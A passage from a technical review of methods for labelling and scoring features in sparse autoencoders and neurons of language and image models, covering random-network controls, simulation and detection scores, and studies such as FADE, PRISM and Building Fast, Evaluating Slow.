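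Karne then checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's top examples in 92 percent of cases, but the missed sentence contained the named concept in only 58 percent. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the concept. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. So the labels had low recall as well as low precision, and some apparent translation failures were labels that were already wrong in English. The exact percentages are uncertain because one person did the check and could see which script each miss came from.

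Some features do respond to inputs very different from those used to find them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, describes autoencoder features learned only from Claude 3 Sonnet's activations on text. Some of them also responded to images of the same concept, and one responded both to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. The paper calls these observations very preliminary. It doesn't report how often features failed to respond in this way, so the examples don't conflict with Karne's results.

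The choice of texts may even determine how readable a whole network appears, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues in reply to reports by the company Goodfire that most neurons have a single function. A major reason to study a model's internals is to explain or predict unexpected behaviour, which often arises on unusual inputs. A method that works on familiar documents may not work on those inputs. The post proposes testing methods on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, system prompts, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

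The post reports no data, so it doesn't show that the neurons are less readable on such texts. But Karne's labels failed on ordinary sentences from news reports and travel guides, so it is risky to assume that labels stay accurate on much stranger sentences.

### Labelling features in untrained language models

Random directions in a trained network still depend on what the network has learned, so a more drastic control is to use an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights.

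The researchers made the random copies in three ways. Some used the weights the model had before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A third group also had new random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained model but replaced its embeddings with a new random list each time a token appeared.

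The language model Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether the feature fired on the marked tokens in a passage. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect discrimination. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to 0.5.

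Trained and random versions were easier to tell apart in the smallest models, where features from random copies had relatively low scores. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues ran several random seeds only for the 70-million-parameter model, so it's unclear how much the scores of larger random copies vary between seeds.

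The individual features differ much more than their average scores do. In one copy of the model with its initial, untrained weights, a feature fires on the word "papers", whether it refers to academic papers, abrasive papers or a driver's documents. Another fires on "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. A model that had learned English could be expected to treat these meanings differently.

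Heap and colleagues measured this by how widely a feature's activation is spread across different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over its top examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models but generally stayed lower in the random copies, where features with high entropy tended to have poor labels. Only the trained models had a clear group of features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

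### Why an untrained network has features at all

One explanation is that the structure was already in the text. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sum of a few active properties out of many, such as which word is present. It can then be written as $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. If a layer multiplies it by random weights $W$, the output is

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The same few properties are active in the output, but in new directions, which an autoencoder can learn. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, but small simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure can survive them.

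The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs have little structure. In the simulations, passing featureless random numbers through a small untrained network made them considerably easier for an autoencoder to represent with a few active features. Heap and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations. The control with inconsistent tokens somewhat favours the first, since labels stopped working when the same token no longer had the same representation.

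A coherent label doesn't prove that the network has learned to compute what the label names, since a feature in an untrained copy can have an equally coherent label. But the label may still correctly describe what makes the unit fire. "The word 'papers'" accurately describes the first feature's input, even though the untrained network makes no useful predictions for the feature to contribute to. High scores in random copies therefore don't show that labels in the trained model are wrong.

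Some of the labels in the random copies are wrong. One feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the labeller described it as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. A person would probably have noticed the repeated word at once, and a stronger language model might have too.

Other tests do separate trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. In untrained versions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, its automatic search found one feature among 600 candidates, and that feature grouped unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". The search may find so little because, unlike an autoencoder, it can't easily combine traces of one token from many dimensions. *Near-Floor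 Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares autoencoders for a trained and a random copy of the language model SmolLM2-135M. A measure based on the geometry of their features distinguished the two copies in all ten layers tested. The measure doesn't use labels, so it gives evidence of learned structure but doesn't show what any feature means.

### Autoencoders with random parts

An autoencoder might also get good label scores without finding the directions that the trained network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by leaving the language model trained and restricting parts of the autoencoder to random values. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each version of the autoencoder and then predicted which of 100 passages would activate each feature. Half of the passages activated the feature, at varying strengths.

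With an ordinary autoencoder, the predictions were right 90 percent of the time. They were right 88 percent of the time in one restricted version, where the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting point. This loose limit still allows a component of length 0.6 in a new direction. The autoencoder could also learn freely when each feature should fire, which is what the labels describe. The high score is therefore a reason to doubt that a well-labelled feature has the model's own direction, but only a weak reason to doubt the label as a description of the input.

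Another version fixed the weights that determine when a feature fires, so each feature was a random direction with a learned threshold. This version is much closer to the earlier experiments on random directions. Only about 30 percent of its features had labels that were right more than 70 percent of the time, whereas in BERT both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the top-ten lists for random directions. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the difference is what one would expect if random directions have coherent top examples and less coherent weaker ones.

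Korznikov and colleagues also created synthetic data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic version, three of the four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the data fairly well but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

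### Testing against an explicit alternative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such controls a routine statistical test. The researcher first chooses a score $T$ for the explanation, such as the average accuracy of the labels. They then build $B$ alternative networks that lack the thing in question, apply the whole procedure to each one, and count how often an alternative scores at least as well as the real network:

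$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose labels for a trained network have an average accuracy of 0.85, and 12 of 99 random copies reach this or more. Then $p = 13/100 = 0.13$, which is too high to rule out that an untrained network would do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, which is low enough to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT detected whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and even random layers pass it on.

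The right control depends on the claim being tested. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether training those layers adds anything beyond the embeddings. Randomly rotating the activations tests whether neurons are special directions, and takes very little compute. Rotation would be a poor test for a sparse autoencoder, however, because the autoencoder could learn the rotated directions almost as easily as the original ones. Controls for autoencoder features take more compute, because each randomised copy of the network requires a new autoencoder and new labels.

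The paper calls passing such a test a low bar. Two competing labels for one unit, such as "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines", could both pass. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. A label from top examples could reasonably count as a hypothesis until someone relies on it.

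## Scoring labels against a unit's whole range of activations

Someone who knows only a unit's label should be able to predict, at least roughly, when the unit fires. Researchers now usually have a language model make these predictions, which can test thousands of labels on passages from anywhere in the activation range. How strongly a good score supports a label depends mainly on which passages the test includes.

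### Simulation, detection and generation

In *simulation*, a language model uses the label to estimate the unit's activation at every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations.

Suppose the label is "lengths of time" and the passage is "Roast the lamb for three hours". The feature's activation is 8.2 on "hours" and 0 on the other words. If the model estimates 8 for "hours", 4 for "three" and 0 for the rest, the correlation between the estimated and actual activations is 0.88.

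In *detection*, the model only has to say whether the unit fires on each passage. Researchers often use equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, in which case

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of firing passages accepted} + \text{share of non-firing passages rejected}\right)$$

If a model accepts 16 of 20 firing passages and rejects 19 of 20 others, its accuracy is 87.5 percent. Korznikov and colleagues used this kind of test on their partly random autoencoders.

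In *generation*, the model writes new passages that fit the label. The score is the share of these passages on which the unit fires, which estimates the label's precision. If the unit fires on seven of ten, the score is 0.7.

People can run the same test by hand and improve the label as they go. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. The researchers wrote more tests and found that the feature also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on typing errors in English prose. It also fired on division by zero, so the label "typos in code" was too narrow. They settled on a broad range of errors in code, but did not claim that the feature fires on every kind of error.

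The three tests can give very different results for the same label. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, the invented unit from earlier fires strongly on 200 of the 1,000 about topic A and weakly on 1,800 of the 2,000 about topic B. Its strongest examples suggest the label "A". We assume that the language model predicts the same strong activation for every passage about A and zero for everything else.

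| Test of the label "A" | Passages in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The 5 strongest and 5 random ones | Perfect correlation in about 88% of samples |
| Simulation | The whole corpus | Correlation of 0.28 |
| Detection | The strongest, and random non-firing ones | 99.6% accuracy |
| Detection | Random firing ones, and random non-firing ones | 55% accuracy |
| Generation | 10 new ones about A | The unit fires on about 2 |

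### OpenAI's scores and an audit of the best ones

Scoring by simulation comes from OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2, in which GPT-4 wrote the labels and simulated the neurons. According to Huang and colleagues, each label was scored on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent, had labels that scored at least 0.8.

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of these best-scored neurons. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on those sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for sentences on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted the label. The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random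 neurons, F1 was zero, so the labels carried some information about their neurons.

One of the audited labels was "color-related words". The neuron fired in a sentence about shades of violet and pink but not on "magenta", and it also fired in a sentence about someone opening a bakery. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A higher threshold would probably have raised recall and lowered precision.

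A high simulation score can coexist with many errors because the test rarely includes the inputs that would expose them. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001", which has a precision of 50 percent if each year counts equally. Only an excerpt containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If a share $q$ of the corpus contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

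$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the mistake goes unnoticed 99.5 percent of the time. Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All of the simulation scores were at least 0.8, which would weaken any correlation, but within that range, higher scores didn't help to find the more accurate labels.

The audit also suggests that a label can overstate how special its neuron is. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect each label's concept from the activations of 16 neurons. Its F1 was 0.73 when the neurons had similar labels and 0.69 when they were selected at random.

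Current models would probably write better labels, but that wouldn't solve the sampling problem, which comes from the choice of excerpts.

### Leaving the strongest examples out of the test

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) adapted OpenAI's procedure to features of small Pythia models. They measured each feature on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and rescaled its activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a label from five of the 20 strongest fragments. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other strong fragments and on five random fragments in which the feature's activation varied. They calculated the correlation over these 640 tokens.

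Many labels scored poorly even when the test included strongly activating fragments. Labels for the first five features in one dictionary scored from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a label about the number 5 and personal names.

When the researchers used only random fragments, scores dropped significantly, as OpenAI had also found, so the earlier scores had depended partly on the strongly activating fragments. The autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives, which included random directions and the model's own dimensions, especially in early layers.

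The lower scores may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small random sample will probably contain no strong activations for most features, and so will tend to underestimate the true correlation. For the invented unit, ten random passages have a 2 percent chance of including one that activates it strongly. A large enough random sample would solve this, but it would require scoring many more passages. Another solution, which requires fewer, is to sample deliberately from every part of the range and then weight the results by how often each part occurs.

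### Ratings at every level of activation

Bricken and colleagues thought earlier work, including their own, had concentrated too much on the strongest examples, so they divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated examples from 412 intervals across 162 units without knowing whether each unit was a neuron or an autoencoder feature. He rated how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the unit promotes in the model's output.

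The median rating was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. The researchers considered anything rated above 8 quite interpretable. Feature intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretation better than those with weaker activations.

The gap between features and neurons is too large to attribute to one person's taste, but the ratings don't measure the share of firings that a label describes correctly. Because the intervals have equal width, the rare strong activations get much more weight than their share of firings. For the invented unit, the 90 percent of firings that concern topic B would fall into only one or two of the 11 intervals. The study also left out 460 of the 4,096 features, which never or almost never fired.

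Bricken and colleagues then had Claude write a label for each feature and use it to simulate activations on 60 examples of nine tokens each. They drew half of the examples from across the activation range and used weights to correct for this. Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. It also used the labels to judge whether a unit promotes a given output token, and was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This second test used the tokens each unit promotes most, so it gives little evidence about weaker effects.

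For a few features, a simple rule can decide whether a token fits the label, so the test needs no language model. The Arabic-script feature's activation correlated at 0.74 with such a rule over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.80 for a DNA-sequence feature, 0.55 for Hebrew, and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

A low correlation can result from a flawed rule. The base64 rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. The DNA rule rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space, although the feature correctly fires on it. Bricken and colleagues examined a sample of disagreements between the DNA rule and the feature, and in all but two, the feature had fired on real DNA. A language model that judges whether text fits a label can make similar mistakes, which are harder to find because there is no written rule to check.

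*Scaling Monosemanticity* used a language model in this role because the features it studied were too abstract for such rules. Claude 3 Opus rated how well descriptions of four features (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure) fitted about 1,000 activations of each. It judged all the strongly activating inputs highly consistent with the descriptions, and the fit got worse as activations weakened. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret. In a separate comparison, randomly selected features got significantly better ratings than randomly selected neurons.

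These ratings cover only text on which the feature fires, so they measure a label's recall. The researchers found precision harder to measure because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they ran the model on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature for each version. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one very famous bridge and isn't an estimate of precision.

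### What weak activations contain

Weak activations are often related to the label. Even when the Arabic-script feature barely fires, Arabic script is about 190 times as common as in the training text overall. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The connection is much looser for the transport feature, which fires weakly on instructions about which holes to pass mechanical parts through.

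*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists several possible explanations. The strength of an activation might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or a feature might fire fully on central examples and partly on related ones. In both cases, the label is roughly right and needs only a note about degree. But the autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or unrelated features with overlapping directions may interfere with each other. Some weak activations would then have nothing to do with the concept. Finally, the label may be slightly wrong in a way that strong examples don't reveal.

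There is evidence that a neuron's activations can have different meanings at different strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several kinds of language model and found that even neurons strongly associated with one concept consistently responded to others. The activations for each concept tended to form a separate cluster with little overlap. Such neurons resemble the invented unit, but the finding doesn't show that autoencoder features behave the same way.

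Bricken and colleagues and *Scaling Monosemanticity* both argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's output. The argument is good for a one-layer model, where a feature's effect is nearly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that it is less secure for deeper models. Even if it holds for each token, weak activations may matter more in total because there are so many of them, as with topic B in the invented case.

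A useful check is therefore to weight each firing by its activation and measure what share of the total activation fits the label. Bricken and colleagues did this for the Arabic-script feature and found that Arabic script accounted for most of the total. Another option is to set small activations to zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that this can make features more specific without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. A label probably doesn't need to explain activations that can be removed with so little effect on reconstruction.

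### Features that don't fire on similar text

A low generation score doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the feature fails to activate on some relevant text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids this problem by testing features without their labels. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, including ten that activate it most strongly, and had it write ten similar ones. In early trials, they also included an automated label in the prompt, but the new texts then activated the feature less often. They think some of the labels were too general.

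They compared the results with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict activations on new text from the label. Eight features scored above 0.9 but fired on none of their ten new texts. For three of the eight, the test may be at fault, because the texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, so those words had no preceding context.

Less than 1 percent of the features with high scores fail this completely. But the researchers kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they started with. They excluded features with too few examples and those that often didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Across 112 smaller autoencoders, the second rule raised the average share of new texts on which features fired from 83 percent to 98 percent. Some of the excluded features may work well on longer passages, but a short label is less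 likely to describe a feature that depends on distant context.

The automated score was sometimes too low as well. Features that fired reliably on new texts but had low scores mostly looked interpretable when the researchers inspected them. Overall, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.24.

The gaps exist partly because autoencoder training rewards having few active features. A feature for mathematics may not fire on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires there instead, which researchers call *feature absorption*. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder case, a feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on those in words such as "we'll" and "don't", which activate other features. The label "apostrophes" has nearly perfect recall for this feature, but its precision is much lower.

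Larger dictionaries have more specific features that can take over in this way. In one family of autoencoders, features fired on an average of 92 to 94 percent of similar texts when the dictionary had about 65,000 features, and on 85 to 87 percent when it had a million. Absorption would explain this trend, but the study did not test whether it does.

### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use several scores together to find out why a label and a feature don't match. Three of them concern the feature's input. *Clarity* compares activations on new texts written from the label with activations on random natural texts. If $p$ is the chance that a text from the first group activates the feature more strongly than one from the second, then

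$$\text{clarity} = |2p - 1|$$

A $p$ of 0.5 gives a clarity of 0, and a $p$ of 0.9 gives 0.8. *Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural texts alone, after a language model rates whether each one contains the concept. *Purity* measures whether the strongest of these activations occur only on texts that contain the concept, averaged over all possible thresholds. Clarity is closest to a label's precision, and purity is closest to its recall. The fourth score measures the feature's effect on the model's output and requires an intervention.

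Puri and colleagues illustrate the method with four features.

| What the feature responds to | What the label gives | Scores | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expression "under someone's belt" | "Belt" | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The label is imprecise |
| "Each", and many unrelated words | "Each" | Reduced clarity and purity | The feature is mixed |
| One main concept, and others | The main concept | Low purity | The feature is polysemantic |
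| Something narrower than the label | Too broad a concept | Low responsiveness and purity | The label is too broad |

The "belt" case shows why it helps to test a label on both natural and newly written text. Most natural passages that activate the feature mention a belt, so the label looks good on them. But a language model asked to write about belts will mostly describe clothing.

The scores can't always separate a problem with the feature from a problem with the label, because purity is low both for a polysemantic feature and for an overly broad label. Even for a polysemantic feature, a longer label that lists all of its meanings could raise purity, and Puri and colleagues would count such a label as a good description.

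Relabelling the same features gives clearer evidence, because any improvement must come from the labels. On an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, labels from Neuronpedia averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity, while Puri and colleagues' labels averaged 0.57, 0.78 and 0.69. The Neuronpedia labels were therefore responsible for at least these differences in the scores. The comparison somewhat favours the new labels, because the researchers had used the same scores to improve their prompt.

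With their labels, autoencoder features had higher purity than neurons in the same model (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). This is consistent with features that fire on one kind of thing but miss many instances of it. Some features, like the "belt" feature, had low clarity and fairly high purity, which suggests that their labels needed more precise wording. On an autoencoder with about 65,000 features, the researchers' labels had a clarity of only 0.46.

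Puri and colleagues also examined published labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that already had simulation scores. The top 10 percent by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron, and their purity was worse. The model that wrote these labels was trained on examples that scored well in simulation, so it may have become good at that test in particular. A score used as evidence should therefore not also be used to train or select the labels.

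The scores depend on the model that judges the text. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the judging, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, but on only 79 percent of those that GPT-4o rated as clearly containing it. Current models are probably more accurate, but the study's absolute scores deserve less weight than the differences between scores.

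### Testing features against human annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used photographs that people had already annotated instead of a judging model. The photographs came from two collections, one of birds annotated for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and one of everyday scenes annotated for 80 kinds of object. For each concept, the researchers searched an image autoencoder for the feature whose firing best matched the annotations, as measured by F1.

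They also let a small group of features represent a concept. They picked the best feature, set aside the images it covered, and then looked for another that covered the rest. Groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did. A feature can therefore be a poor detector of a concept even when the autoencoder as a whole represents the concept fairly well, as one would expect from absorption.

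Searching for the best match inflates the score, because a larger dictionary has more chances to match a concept by luck. The F1 of untrained autoencoders rose steadily with dictionary size, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted it from the F1 of the trained ones. After this correction, groups of up to ten features from one type of autoencoder scored 0.34 on the everyday scenes with a dictionary of 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048, which is above chance but far from perfect.

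A feature can still match a label well because it responds to a correlated property. In one dictionary, the four top images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one showed no ball. To separate such properties, the researchers used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a striped or plain breast, or a scene with and without an umbrella. The final set had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

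Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in whether the matched features fire when the editor adds their concept, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change when it removes the concept. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose adding stripes switches the matched features on in 40 of 100 pairs and off in 5. Then $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. If removing the plain pattern switches its features off in 30 pairs and on in 5, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.25 and the score is 0.60. A feature that responds to tennis courts would hardly change when the ball disappears, so it would score close to zero.

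The match with annotations didn't reliably predict this score. On everyday scenes, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better or about as well, but in three of the four autoencoder designs, the response to edits eventually declined as the dictionaries grew. A label chosen for its F1 on ordinary photographs may therefore name something that merely appears alongside what the feature detects.

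The researchers rechecked a sample of edited bird image pairs that their automatic filter had passed, and rejected about 11 percent. Annotations can also be too narrow or wrong. Three of the top four images for "orange upperparts" showed birds with orange feathers on their undersides, so "orange feathers" would have been a better label. A feature that responds to something nobody annotated gets no score, so the method is unsuitable for judging labels that describe new discoveries.

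### Which score exposes which error

Scores themselves need testing. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng propose sanity checks that make a label much too narrow or much too broad and see whether its score falls. An invented example shows how much the result depends on which score is used. A unit fires equally strongly on all 1,000 passages about dogs in a corpus of 100,000, and on nothing else. Half of those passages are about spaniels, and another 1,000 passages in the corpus are about other pets. The correct label, "dogs", gets the highest possible value on every score in the table.

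| Score | "Spaniels" (too narrow) | "Pets" (too broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 100% |
| Precision, which generation estimates | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy over the whole corpus | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Detection, half firing and half random non-firing passages | 75% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation over the whole corpus | 0.71 | 0.70 |

F1 and correlation are clearly lower for both wrong labels, while accuracy over the whole corpus hardly changes for either. Detection shows that "spaniels" is wrong but misses the error in "pets", because random passages are rarely about cats or hamsters. Including near misses makes that error detectable. If half of the non-firing passages were about other pets, detection accuracy for "pets" would drop to about 75 percent.

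The table assumes that the firing passages are a random sample. If spaniels activated the unit most strongly and the test used only its strongest examples, the label "spaniels" would pass detection easily. The test must therefore sample from the whole range to catch a label that is too narrow or leaves out a second meaning.

Generation catches labels that are too broad, but a low score can also come from gaps in the feature. Writing some texts from the label and others from the feature's examples helps to distinguish these causes. If only the texts based on examples activate the feature, the label is probably the problem, and if neither kind does, the feature probably has gaps. None of these scores can distinguish tennis from tennis balls unless some inputs show only one of them.

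A practical minimum is to run both detection, using firing passages from the whole range, and generation. For the unit that fires on topics A and B, the label "A" fails both tests. The label "A or B" scores 99.5 percent in detection, but if half of the newly written passages concern each topic, the unit fires on only 55 percent of them. It fires on 20 percent of the passages about A and 90 percent of those about B, so the next step would be to find out what distinguishes the few passages about A that do activate it.

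## Experiments that compare ways of choosing and showing the examples

Some researchers label the same units several times, using different examples each time, to see which examples produce the best labels. These comparisons mean little if the labels' scores vary just as much for unrelated reasons.

### How much scores vary for unrelated reasons

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, measured this for autoencoder features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used four corpora (the mixed collection the Pile, web text, Wikipedia and computer code), five random draws of ten from each feature's 100 strongest examples, two labelling models, three rewordings of each label and three autoencoder designs. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

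The table gives the percentage of variance in scores that each choice accounted for, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. For the fourth score, *fuzzing*, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Purity | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 24 / 23 | 48 / 29 |
| Draw of examples | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 63 / 62 | 11 / 8 |
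| Labelling model | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 6 |
| Wording of the label | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 7 / 5 | 29 / 57 |
| Autoencoder design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The choice of text mattered far more than the autoencoder's design, which is what many papers use these scores to compare. But each column adds up to about 100 without counting differences between features, so the table can't show whether the choices matter more than the features themselves. For that, the researchers used the intraclass correlation:

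$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps roughly the same score, and a value near 0 means that nearly all the variance comes from changes in the procedure. For rewordings, the ICC was between 0.82 and 0.93 in simulation and detection. For new draws, it was about zero in simulation and at most 0.18 in detection. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

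These results measure how stable the scores are, and the labels themselves may have been fine. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers conclude that the passages used for scoring caused the difference. The averages support this, since the mean simulation score for Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Chance differences that affect each feature separately should nearly cancel out in an average over about 240 features, so something common to the whole draw must have changed.

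Low stability across corpora is harder to interpret, since a feature for Python code may rightly score low on Wikipedia. This can't explain the results for the Pile and the web text, which are both general collections. In simulation, the lists of the ten best features for these two corpora overlapped less than chance would predict.

The tests also weren't fully independent of the labelling. The paper describes its scoring passages as held out, but it also reports using the ten strongest passages both as evidence for the label and as the firing examples in detection. The researchers recommend repeating any evaluation with several draws and reporting how well the results agree. In the experiments below, a gain of a few points on one set of test examples is therefore weak evidence unless the competing labels were scored on exactly the same test.

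### Examples from further down the range

A labeller who sees only the strongest examples may miss a second meaning. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, address this by sampling more widely and giving each unit five labels. Their method has three steps:

1. Rank text excerpts by the unit's mean activation, and take 1,000 spread evenly over the top 1 percent.
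2. Convert each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the excerpts into five clusters.
3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and ask for a short description of what they share.

Clustering would probably separate the two topics for the invented unit that fires strongly on topic A and weakly on topic B, because the top 1 percent of its corpus contains 200 passages about A and 800 about B. A unit with a single meaning should get five similar labels, so the researchers use the similarity between labels to measure how polysemantic a unit is. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, got labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

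To test a label, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote ten new texts that fit it. The AUC score is the chance that one of these texts activates the unit more than a random text does, so guessing should score 0.5. The new texts are independent of the examples, but the same model also wrote the labels.

For 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five labels had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. Most of this advantage comes from having five attempts. When the researchers gave each neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of them still scored 0.65. A neuron's own five labels averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's. So the method usually finds at least one good label, but it helps readers much less if they don't know which one that is.

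The method also did poorly on autoencoder features. The best of five labels scored 0.57 for features of GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for features of a Gemma model, no better than a competing method that uses one label. The test may be partly responsible, because it averages activations over texts of up to 512 tokens, which dilutes the activations of a feature that fires on only a few tokens.

Kopf and colleagues then took the examples from other parts of the activation range.

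| Source of the examples | Best of five labels | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Control: random sentences in random clusters | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Labels from the lowest quarter did no better than labels from random sentences. This doesn't show that weak activations have no describable content, because a label scores well only if texts based on it activate the neuron more than random texts do. A perfect description of what activates the neuron least would produce texts with unusually low activations and score below 0.5.

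The more useful comparison is between the first two rows, where widening the range from 1 to 25 percent didn't worsen the results. But the labeller still saw only the strongest excerpts in each cluster, so the experiment provides little evidence about examples from the middle of the range. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* summarises earlier work by Paulo and colleagues that compared sampling methods for text. Labels from top examples were concise and specific but didn't cover the whole range of activations, while labels from examples spread across the range could be too broad.

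### Examples that don't activate the unit

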